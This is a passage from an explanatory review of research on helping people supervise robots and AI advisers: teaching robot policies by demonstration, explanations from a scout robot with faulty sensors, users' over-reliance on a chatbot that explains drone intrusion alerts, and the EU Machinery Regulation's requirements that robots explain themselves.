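where w is the list of weights and μ counts how often each feature occurs along a path. The first detour has two more steps and one less patch of mud than the direct path, so the condition is 2w_step − w_mud ≥ 0. With the robot's real weights of −1 and −3, the left side is 1, as it should be.

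What people learn from a demonstration depends on what they expected. Someone who already expects the robot to avoid mud learns nothing from the first detour but a lot from seeing it drive through. The software therefore tracks many beliefs the person might hold about the weights. After each demonstration, it lowers the probability of each belief according to how much that belief conflicts with what the person saw. It then predicts what people with different remaining beliefs would expect in each situation, and picks the demonstration that would rule out the most wrong beliefs. It can also introduce the features gradually, for example by comparing mud with steps before adding recharging.

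*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) tested this way of choosing demonstrations on 216 people. Participants watched five or seven demonstrations in each of three grid games, then drew the path they thought the robot would take in new grids. They were right 86% of the time on easy grids, 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones. A grid counted as hard if few of the beliefs a learner was likely to hold would lead to the right path.

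Choosing demonstrations for their surprise value raised accuracy on hard grids from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%. These demonstrations also took people more mental effort. People were less confident on harder grids, so they had at least some sense of when they might be wrong.

In the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues compared three ways of teaching with 206 people. The first group saw only demonstrations. The second also took short tests and saw the right answer after a mistake. The third received the full programme, in which a mistake led to further demonstrations and tests until the person had corrected it. The main measure was *regret*, the reward lost by following the path a person predicted instead of the robot's best path. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full programme. Only the difference between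 the full programme and demonstrations only was significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the robot, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

### Explaining and correcting wrong paths

Narayan started from the version with tests and answers, and changed only the tests. Everyone saw the same demonstrations of a robot taxi and a robot that could pick up a skateboard, with coloured shapes standing in for things like mud. The tests also used the same grids for everyone, but came in three formats:

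- The control group predicted the robot's path.
- The self-explanation group predicted the path and explained their reasoning in a text box.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then gave the right path and explained that too.

A wrong path teaches most if it reflects a mistake that people actually make. In mathematics lessons, for example, a teacher might use the belief that 0.34 is greater than 0.9 because it has more digits. Narayan took the wrong paths from Lee and colleagues' data. If most of the people who had failed a test gave the same wrong path, Narayan used it as the example. Otherwise, Narayan looked for different paths that came from the same mistaken belief, such as that taking two steps is worse than crossing mud.

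Of the 39 people who took part online, 30 came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The delay mattered because, in classrooms, the benefit of wrong examples often appears only in later tests. The table gives the p-values for differences between the three groups.

| Measure | Right after the lesson | A day later | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct paths | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
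| Regret | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

None of these comes close to significance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they felt the tests had improved their understanding (p = 0.25) or how taxing they found the learning (p = 0.35), so the study supported none of its six hypotheses.

The thesis nevertheless suggests that wrong examples and self-explanation improve memory, because both of those groups got more paths right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer right. This is weak evidence. Only eight of the 13 people in the self-explanation group came back for the second test. People also don't usually improve after a day without lessons, so practice from the first test or chance may explain the rise. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

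The study also can't show that the techniques are ineffective. Some people typed very short or nonsensical explanations, so they hardly received the treatment. The final tests may also have measured the wrong skill, since a supervisor rarely has to draw a robot's best path but does have to notice its mistakes. The erroneous-example group practised noticing mistakes, but the study didn't test whether they got better at it.

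The written explanations were more informative. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning and agreed on 78% of those they both read. Of the 25 people who had to explain their reasoning, 15 mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, as the method assumes. These 15 generally predicted the robot better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the goal, though people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to think in terms of trade-offs. The other ten are a problem for anyone who wants to train a whole workforce this way. One person wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously", which would not help in a situation that no demonstration had covered.

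### When the robot names what it is unsure about

Users can also teach the robot by correcting it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had people guide a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug across a table. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright and low, and stay away from a laptop and from people. Showing all of this at once is hard, and if the arm passes the laptop at different distances across demonstrations, the robot can't determine whether the distance doesn't matter or the teacher was concentrating on the mug.

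Their software handles this in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature, such as distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either attended to the feature or ignored it, and identifies the features that the person probably neglected.
3. The robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
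4. When learning from all the demonstrations, the software relies on the new ones for the named feature and on the old ones for everything else.

Twelve people tried three versions with a real robot arm. They knew all four goals from the start. They gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance to people and distance to the laptop. The researchers chose these features in advance, so the arm always named the right one. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best.

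| Version | What happened before the request | Average change | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Nothing | −0.018 | 2 |
| Rollout | The arm showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 | 5 |
| Explanation | The arm's prompt named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 5 |

The explanation version did significantly better than both others (p < 0.001), but the software had applied the weighting in step 4 only to that version. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the explanation version scored −0.017, about the same as the others. So the experiment offers no good evidence that explanations led people to give better corrections. The gain came mainly from telling the robot what each correction was about. Asking people for that information still has a practical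 benefit, but it was small here, about 2% of the scale.

The explanations changed what people paid attention to. Most said they had concentrated on the named feature, while after a rollout they often misjudged what the robot had got wrong. However, they interpreted the request in opposite ways. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people showed it how to work safely near the laptop, and others kept the arm as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but people's distances varied much more. This ambiguity is serious for a safety limit, and a question such as "how close may I come to the laptop?" would probably get more useful answers. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the workload.

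One rollout may have been too little to learn from. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024) had 26 people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid. After each round of teaching, some of them saw five of the robot's paths from different starting points, with a mix of successes and failures that roughly matched its actual success rate. Gu and colleagues report that seeing the paths improved the robot's performance, the efficiency of the teaching and people's understanding of the robot. They cite earlier work by Sena and colleagues in which showing people the robot's paths helped only if the paths revealed how well it coped with places it hadn't been taught about. Most of the 26 said they had at least moderate experience with robotics, so novices may benefit less.

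### What people make of a success rate

A person who buys a household robot may be given its success rate instead of being taught its policy. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training interpret such figures. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose learned model that lets a robot attempt many tasks on request, including ones nobody has tested it on.

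The researchers showed 101 people 16 kitchen tasks, such as closing an oven door. For each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, the most likely way it would fail, its real success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from that similar task. They said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The estimates were actually test results, so they were probably more accurate than a real robot's estimates would be.

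All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, and a large majority called each of them useful. People were more comfortable with a robot when its success rate was higher. Descriptions of failures did not make them more comfortable, which is sensible, since learning that a robot may drop the pan lid is not a reason to feel more comfortable with it.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and even with it they were right only 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. Someone who predicted success whenever the rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody was asked for a yes-or-no prediction and the researchers counted "neutral" answers as predictions of failure, but it gives no sign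 that people used the estimate well.

Sheidlower and colleagues also see possible overconfidence, because the estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when people were most confident. However, only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%, so people may have used the top of the confidence scale for the best robots available.

Success rates have other weaknesses as safety information. Many of these rates came from five attempts. Four successes out of five is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. A success rate also treats all failures alike, so a robot that stops because a child is in the way counts the same as one that fails by knocking the child over. Several participants asked how bad a failure could be. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, and one wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything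 or anyone".

### Attention to a second task

An older experiment, *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, tested whether telling people about a robot in advance changes how closely they watch it. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map beside them for about a minute. They had to press a button if it entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Everyone supervised three runs on three maps. The robot made no mistakes in one run and one mistake in each of the others.

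The researchers used the game to measure trust, on the assumption that people who trust a robot look at it less and play better. Across the whole experiment, the explanation had no significant effect on how people played, but its effect varied with the map (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for game losses). People with the explanation pressed more keys and lost less often on the first two maps, but not on the third, though neither difference was significant on any single map. This fits the researchers' view that an explanation makes up for a robot's novelty, which wears off. But everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the third map itself may have caused the change.

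The questionnaires didn't show that the explanation raised trust, although people's ratings fell clearly when the robot made a mistake. Measuring attention may therefore detect effects that ratings miss. But it can't show whether people were right to look away. They had just been told that the robot avoided certain squares, and it then entered those squares in two runs out of three. This did no measurable harm. People who were given the explanation reported mistakes about as quickly as the others, and nearly everyone was fast and accurate. But the mistakes were easy to see, and a late button press had no consequences. Rosenthal and Carter acknowledge that their explanation could have led people to assume the robot wouldn't make mistakes. It would have been safer to also tell people when the robot might make them.

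### Preparing for situations that rarely occur

Demonstrations of ordinary work prepare people poorly for the moments when a safety constraint overrides the robot's usual behaviour. If a safety filter acts on one trip in 200, ten randomly chosen trips have only about a 5% chance of including an example, so someone has to choose the rare cases deliberately.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, did this by looking for situations in which the robot's choice of action matters most. A state s is critical if

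$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t,$$

where A is the set of actions and t is a threshold. In words, the best action is much better than the average one. On an empty road it hardly matters whether a car drifts slightly left or right, but it matters a great deal when the car in front brakes. The software took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, grouped similar ones together and showed the most critical step from each of ten groups.

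Sixty people learned about two simulated cars, one of which couldn't handle some simple traffic situations. Each person saw either the ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of driving for each car. Then they looked at pictures of new situations and rated how likely they would be to take control. Only people who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse car than from the better one.

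This is the best evidence here that teaching people in advance can help them decide when to intervene, but it has two weaknesses. People who had seen the critical states were less inclined than the others to take over from either car, including the worse one. They could tell the cars apart better, but weren't necessarily more watchful. In a separate study using the game Pong, almost half of the people who had seen the software act correctly in critical states would still have taken over unnecessarily in similar ones.

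The software also picks critical states using the robot's own estimates. If a robot has never learned that a person stepping out from behind a shelf is dangerous, that situation won't be among the ten, and the supervisor has to notice that it is missing. Huang and colleagues accept that this puts a heavy burden on the user. A separate shield or filter is a better starting point, because engineers can search its records or a simulation for cases where it changed the robot's action. They would still need to add cases where its sensors or model fail.

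Deciding how many rare cases to show is harder. Gu and colleagues' software shows people five paths and rounds the number of failures up, so they see one failure even if the robot fails from only 2% of starting points. That makes failure look ten times as common as it is. Showing the success rate alongside the examples, as Gu and colleagues did, would correct that impression.

Even well-chosen demonstrations can't teach a limit completely, because people infer trade-offs from them. If a robot takes ten extra steps to keep away from a person, viewers learn that coming close is at least as bad as taking ten extra steps, but no number of detours can show them that it is forbidden. A supervisor who thinks it is only undesirable might let the robot cross the limit when time is short, assuming there is a good reason. The limit therefore has to be stated in words. Demonstrations can then add details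 that the statement omits, such as how the filtered robot from the earlier example starts to slow at 1.5 m when its limit is half a metre.

People also have to remember the lesson until they need it. Narayan's second test came after a day or so, but a supervisor may go months before a filter fails. Refresher training could use wrong examples. The supervisor might see the filtered robot still moving at 1.0 m/s when it is 1 m from a person, and have to say what is wrong and when to press stop.

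## Robots whose safety advice is sometimes wrong

A scout robot goes ahead of a human teammate, looks for danger and recommends precautions. The teammate has to decide each time whether to believe it, whereas the supervisor of a moving robot watches for moments when it should have slowed down and didn't. Researchers at the University of Southern California have studied one simulated scout in several experiments. They control which of its recommendations are wrong, so they can check whether explanations help people catch its mistakes.

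### A scout with a faulty camera

The robot scout and its human teammate search buildings in a foreign town. The robot enters each building first, carrying a microphone, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the teammate chooses whether to put on protective gear. The gear protects against every threat but takes about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off. A teammate who enters a dangerous building without it dies in the game, and the search starts again. With or without the gear, the teammate finds out on entering whether the robot was right.

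In the first version, from 2016, the robot planned its behaviour rather than learning it. It planned from a model that assigns probabilities to things the robot can't see directly, such as a 33% chance of toxic chemicals in a shop. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes sentence templates for each part of this model, including the robot's confidence, its sensor readings and the known error rates of its sensors.

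Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation. They analysed data from 140 people, who each searched 24 buildings over three missions. About half had a robot that was always right. The rest had one whose camera missed gunmen, so it wrongly called a building safe in about one recommendation in six. The table shows the averages for the faulty robot.

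| Measure | No explanation | Stated confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

When the robot was sometimes wrong, both explanations significantly affected every measure except how often people followed it. They had no significant effect on any measure when the robot was always right.

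People trusted the faulty robot with an explanation almost as much as the perfect one, which scored between 6.18 and 6.57. Their decisions improved as well, so the high trust doesn't necessarily mean they over-trusted it. They probably decided better because of how the robot failed. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone could still pick up an unfriendly conversation. This conflict between the sensors lowered the robot's stated confidence, so a person could learn to put the gear on whenever it fell below, say, 75%. Someone who heard the sensor readings could notice the conflict directly.

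The two groups felt they understood the robot about equally well, even though a confidence figure doesn't explain how the robot reached its decision. This concerns Wang and colleagues. Someone who heard only percentages could avoid being shot but couldn't have told a technician that the camera was broken.

### Reading reasons from a learned policy

The next version of the scout learned through reinforcement learning, with penalties for deaths and lost time. Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied this robot's decision-tree explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*. The robot fits a tree to its own policy, so the tree describes what the robot will recommend, whereas the trees that Rieder and colleagues computed describe which actions a shield permits.

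In an invented example, each of the three sensors reports either a threat or nothing, which gives eight possible combinations of readings. Suppose the policy has learned to recommend gear whenever the chemical sensor or the camera reports a threat, which covers six of the eight. To build a tree, the software looks for the sensor whose readings best separate those six from the other two. The chemical sensor works well because all four combinations in which it reports a threat lead to gear. The microphone is useless because three in four combinations lead to gear whatever it reports. The finished tree checks the chemical sensor, then the camera, and doesn't use the microphone.

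*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) summarises how the robot used its decision tree to give two kinds of explanation. It explained a decision by reporting the path through the tree. For example, it might say that a place was dangerous because the robot's sensors had detected traces of chemicals. It also explained what it had learned, by comparing the tree before and after its latest update.

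Suppose the example robot hears hostile voices but its other sensors report nothing. It declares the building safe, and the teammate dies. Before the mistake, it valued "safe" at −2 for these readings and "dangerous" at −5, because of the time the gear takes. The death counts as −100. If each result moves an estimate 2% of the way towards what happened, the new value of "safe" is

$$-2+0.02\times(-100+2)=-3.96.$$

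This is still better than −5, so the tree stays the same and the robot will make the same mistake next time. If each result moves the estimate 5% of the way towards that result, the value falls to −6.9, the robot's preference reverses, and the tree gains a question about the microphone.

The robot in the experiment could report either outcome. In one sample message, it admits that it misjudged an unemployment office and says that it has updated its model, but that the same readings would still lead to the same recommendation. A careless listener might notice only the admission and the update, and assume that the robot had fixed the problem. The last part of the message is the most valuable to someone overseeing the robot, because it identifies a situation in which the advice may be wrong again.

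Explaining a decision by its path leaves out any evidence that the policy doesn't use. In the example, the robot would justify "safe" by saying that it had found no chemicals and seen no gunmen, but it wouldn't mention the hostile voices, which the 2016 robot would have reported. Fidelity also becomes harder to achieve as the policy grows. A tree can exactly match a policy with eight possible inputs, but a tree fitted to a network that works from camera images would usually only approximate the network.

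Participants read sentences like these but never saw the tree. This may have affected the results, since Tambwekar and Gombolay found that people preferred text but predicted a simulated car's behaviour better from a tree.

### More compliance, more correct decisions

*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analyses data from 148 people in this experiment. The other 2023 paper includes 159, and the difference is probably due to some people skipping a questionnaire. Each person searched 45 buildings with one of three robots. The first gave only its recommendation, the second also explained its decision, and the third explained both its decision and what it had learned. Everyone received the same recommendations in the same order, including five mistakes, the first of which came at building six. Two of the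 mistakes were deadly and three only wasted time.

People with the third robot followed its recommendations significantly more often than people with either of the others, and made significantly more correct decisions. Explaining only the decision was not enough to produce these improvements. The rise in compliance seemed to come from advice against wearing the gear.

The robot's advice to go in without gear is usually right, and following it saves time. But only this advice can get someone killed, because a person who wears the gear survives whatever is inside. An explanation that makes people more willing to leave the gear off therefore helps them at most buildings but puts them in danger at the two where the robot wrongly tells them they don't need it.

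People in this experiment mainly needed to follow the robot more. On average they made 29.4 correct decisions out of 45, while someone who had obeyed every recommendation would have made 40. They must have ignored more than ten of the 40 correct recommendations on average, and more than 15 if they caught all five of the robot's mistakes. An explanation that simply made the robot more persuasive would have improved their score.

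The kind of explanation also seems to have only a small effect on compliance. In Gurney and colleagues' data, which leave out the first building, it accounts for about 4% of the differences between people in how often they complied, and the overall test narrowly misses significance (p ≈ 0.052). People's early behaviour predicted their later compliance better. Those who followed the robot at building seven, straight after its first mistake, followed it about 19 percentage points more often over the remaining 38 buildings than those who did not. A standard questionnaire about willingness to trust other people was a weaker predictor, and people who scored higher on it complied slightly less.

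### Why compliance can't measure oversight

Three invented participants show what compliance and correct decisions leave out. Each receives 40 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones.

| Participant | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 36 of 40 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 91% |
| Ben | 31 of 40 | 5 of 5 | 80% | 69% |
| Cleo | 40 of 40 | 4 of 5 | 98% | 91% |

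Ada and Ben follow the robot's advice equally often, but Ada catches all of its mistakes and Ben catches none. Ada and Cleo make the same number of correct decisions, although Cleo follows four pieces of wrong advice, at least one of them deadly. The number of correct decisions barely reflects such errors because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. A person who goes from following all the wrong advice to following none of it raises their share of correct decisions by only 11 percentage points.

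The two measures together are more informative. If C is compliance, A is the share of correct decisions and e is the share of advice that is wrong, then

$$\text{wrong advice followed}=\frac12+\frac{C-A}{2e},$$

$$\text{right advice followed}=\frac{C+A-e}{2(1-e)}.$$

For Ada, C is 0.80, A is 0.911 and e is 0.111, which means that 0% of the wrong advice and 90% of the right advice were followed. The formulas work whenever there are only two choices, because rejecting wrong advice then always means choosing correctly.

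They also make the 2016 results look better. People followed about 57% of the faulty robot's wrong advice when it gave no explanation, about 28% when it stated its confidence, and about 34% when it gave its sensor readings. (These figures assume that one recommendation in six was wrong. Gurney and colleagues put the error rate at one in five, which would make them 56%, 32% and 36%.) People given either explanation also followed more of the right advice, so overall compliance hardly changed.

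Gurney and colleagues report that people who made more correct choices rated the learned robot as more benevolent, by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale for each extra correct choice, even though the robot's behaviour was the same. They suggest that irrelevant information, such as people's own mood, affected the ratings. But their analysis holds compliance constant, so a person can make more correct choices only by following more right advice and less wrong advice. By the same arithmetic as before, their figures imply that each piece of wrong advice a person followed lowered the rating by about 0.2 points, while following right advice made almost no difference.

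People thus seem to have held the robot's mistakes against it mainly when they had followed its wrong advice. This may be unfair, since someone who put the gear on anyway learned just as much about the robot's reliability. This pattern could also explain why people trusted the faulty robot that gave explanations nearly as much as the perfect one, if the explanations helped them avoid being hurt by its errors. In that case, high trust in a faulty robot isn't always a warning sign, and a designer has to check whether people still follow its wrong advice.

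### Messages with nothing in them

People can also follow a robot just because it gives a reason, whatever the reason is. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated office. A robot first led participants to a meeting room by a bad route, driving a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated characters ran left, while the robot pointed to an exit on the right and, in most versions, displayed a message.

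| The robot's message | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| …because I am a robot? | 25% |
| …because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| …because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

Each group had 59 or 60 people. Psychologists call "Because I am a robot" a *placebic* explanation, which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with an empty reason.

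Nayyar and colleagues claim in their summary that even uninformative messages make people follow the robot more. People did follow it more with each of the first two messages than with no message, but neither difference was significant, as the researchers acknowledge near the end of the paper. Combining the two groups still gives only about p = 0.07. The comparison is further weakened because the figure for no message came from an earlier experiment. The last two messages did have a significant effect.

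The most effective message is also worrying. The robot's exit was the same distance away as the crowd's, not closer. Participants couldn't check the claim and had just watched the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room, yet nearly four times as many followed it as when it displayed nothing. The players who regained trust in Webb and colleagues' firefighting robot couldn't check its reason either. Following the robot did no harm here, so the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, but a robot that was wrong about the exit could have displayed the same sentence.

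Adding detail didn't make people follow the robot's advice more often. In a second experiment with 116 people, a long message about the emergency, the building's exits and the robot's camera persuaded 39%, while a short one about the closest exit persuaded 42%. The long message also delayed people by about 7.5 seconds.

### Drone operators and a system that can be wrong

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that directly measured what people do when a system is wrong. Participants audited security alerts from drone networks after an incident. A learned classifier checks network traffic and flight data for signs that attackers have jammed a drone's communications or fed it false data. The task concerned these intrusion alerts, not the drone's motion, so nobody had to stop a moving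 machine.

The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. Each judged the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the classifier had got right and 6 wrong. One group saw only the classifier's verdicts. A second also had a dashboard with charts showing which measurements had most influenced a verdict, what would have changed it, and what would happen if the operator altered a value. A third could ask a chatbot about the same material. The chatbot ran the appropriate analysis and summarised the result in words. It used Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model.

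Participants made one decision before using their interface and another afterwards. This made it possible to calculate two measures of appropriate reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2022:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right}},$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong}}.$$

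Good oversight needs high scores on two measures. RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) is how often people switch to the system's correct answer after getting it wrong themselves, and RSR (relative positive self-reliance) is how often they keep a correct answer when the system is wrong. If an operator is right at first about three of the classifier's six errors but changes two of those answers to agree with it, the operator's RSR is one third. Someone who always gives in to the system has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never changes an answer has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

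| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

When the system was wrong and operators had started with the right answer, those who saw only verdicts kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the chatbot. Both interfaces raised the share of correct decisions, but operators with the chatbot did about as well as if they had ignored the evidence and agreed with every verdict, which would have made 70% of their decisions correct.

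This barely showed in the questionnaires, where participants on average rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard on trust (4.23 against 4.20), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and the usefulness of the explanations (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the verdicts easier to accept, so people checked the underlying data less.

It is less certain that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The paper reports only a test for differences among all three groups, and with 19 people in each, the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 could be due to chance. The test statistics for the reliance measures also look too large. The statistic for RSR is 38.26, but the averages and spreads in the paper suggest a value nearer 10. The analysis may have treated several results from the same person as independent. The fall in RSR from no explanation to the chatbot would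 probably still be significant under a stricter test, but the rise in RAIR might not.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making people stop and think before they agree with a chatbot, for example by having them match its claim to a trend in a chart when the system's confidence is low. Someone auditing an incident can do this, but an operator with half a second to intervene on a moving robot can't, and would have to practise that kind of checking beforehand.

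### What makes a mistake visible

The same formulas as before give a rough comparison of the drone operators and the scout's teammates. Using them for the drone alerts requires assuming that each decision was either to accept or to reject the verdict.

| System | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout with faulty camera | None | 78% | 57% |
| Scout with faulty camera | Stated confidence | 96% | 28% |
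| Scout with faulty camera | Sensor readings | 91% | 34% |
| Drone alerts | None | 76% | 70% |
| Drone alerts | Dashboard | 93% | 70% |
| Drone alerts | Chatbot | 93% | 80% |

Explanations helped people accept right advice in both experiments, but helped them reject wrong advice only in the first. The dashboard's gain in accuracy apparently came entirely from verdicts that were right. (This can be true even though RSR fell, because RSR ignores the wrong verdicts that people had agreed with from the start.)

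The most likely reason for the difference is how each explanation changed when the system made a mistake. The scout was less confident when its camera failed, and its microphone readings sometimes contradicted its conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues wanted people to study the explanations instead of relying on a percentage, so they made confidence an unreliable clue by choosing alerts for which the classifier was sometimes wrong with high confidence and sometimes right with low confidence. Their participants had to find the error by examining the measurements, which is much harder than noticing that confidence has fallen from 78% to 60%.

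The scout's teammates could also work out what its mistakes looked like, because the same camera failed in the same way throughout and they learned after every building whether the advice had been right. A co-worker who sees a robot wrongly declare an area clear only once a year gets no such practice. The groups with the faulty scout had only 18 to 31 people each.

In the experiment with the learned scout, explaining what the scout had learned made people follow its advice more. Most of that advice was right, so their decisions improved. The experiment does not show whether people became better or worse at spotting the scout's two deadly mistakes. A study of safety advice should compare how often each group followed wrong advice, and count dangerous errors separately from those that only waste time.

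Explanations can help people reject a robot's wrong advice, but the good evidence for this comes from a robot whose explanations contained signs of its own errors. A designer can add such signs by having the robot report every sensor reading that conflicts with its conclusion, including readings its policy ignores. This works only if a second sensor can detect the same danger. A scout robot with only a camera would describe a room the same way whether it was empty or held a gunman the robot had missed.

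## What European law requires robots to tell their operators

Designers have so far decided for themselves whether a robot explains anything. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers of some learned robots to make them communicate what they are about to do and why. Household robots may be exempt, because the regulation excludes domestic appliances that fall under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment.

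### A duty to explain, filed under ergonomics

Annex III of the regulation lists the health and safety requirements for machines. The duty to explain is in its section on ergonomics (1.1.6, point g) and covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to communicate its planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner", such as "what it is going to do and why".

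This wording lets manufacturers argue that an explanation isn't relevant to their machine, or that the "why" is only an example and announcing the action is enough. The second argument is strained, since the brackets contain no other example. Under Annex III, if the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet every objective, the machine must come as close as possible. A manufacturer might rely on that if its robot's caution is trained into a network, with no record of reasons.

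The section is meant to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. A soothing explanation would do that even if it made the operator less likely to catch a mistake, as the chatbot for drone alerts seems to have done. A stricter inspector could cite section 1.2.1, which requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors not lead to hazardous situations, since over-reliance is surely foreseeable by now.

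Other requirements apply whether or not a machine is self-evolving. The information an operator needs to control a machine must be unambiguous, easy to understand, and not so extensive that it overloads them. Designers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is hard to do for any robot that depends on a person watching for rare failures.

### A safety record for the authorities

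Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires self-evolving machines to record data on how their software-based safety systems make decisions. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep the data for one year, "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity on a reasoned request from a national authority. This provision doesn't give workers a right to see the data, even if the robot has nearly hit them.

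A decision trace like the construction robot's could meet this duty if it also covered the moments when the robot decided not to stop. If the camera misses a crouching worker, a log of only stops will have no entry for the moment an investigator most wants to see. It is unclear whether the word "exclusively" prevents a manufacturer from also using the stored record to answer operators' questions. An explanation computed from the robot's present state instead of the record would avoid this problem.

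The same section forbids the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This rule would make it hard to defend a warehouse robot that lets operators mute its warnings, as Zhang and Tron's drone does.

### Which learned parts need an outside assessor

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that always need third-party assessment. Two involve learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For built-in systems, the assessment covers only the system, not the whole machine. A *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state, carries out the assessment.

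Conventional devices that detect people, and logic units that ensure safety functions, are on a more lenient list. Their manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply *harmonised standards* that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European technical standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

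The duty to explain is broader than the requirement for assessment by a notified body, because it applies to self-evolving machines whether or not the learned part has a safety function. A robot with a learned task policy and a hand-written safety filter might therefore be required to give its operator an explanation without its software needing that assessment.

### Is a frozen policy self-evolving?

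Many manufacturers will train a policy once, freeze it and sell the robot. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers such a robot.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" suggests that a frozen policy doesn't qualify, since it never changes. Annex III also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen policy has none. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French technical analysis, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and on that reading, past learning alone doesn't make behaviour self-evolving.

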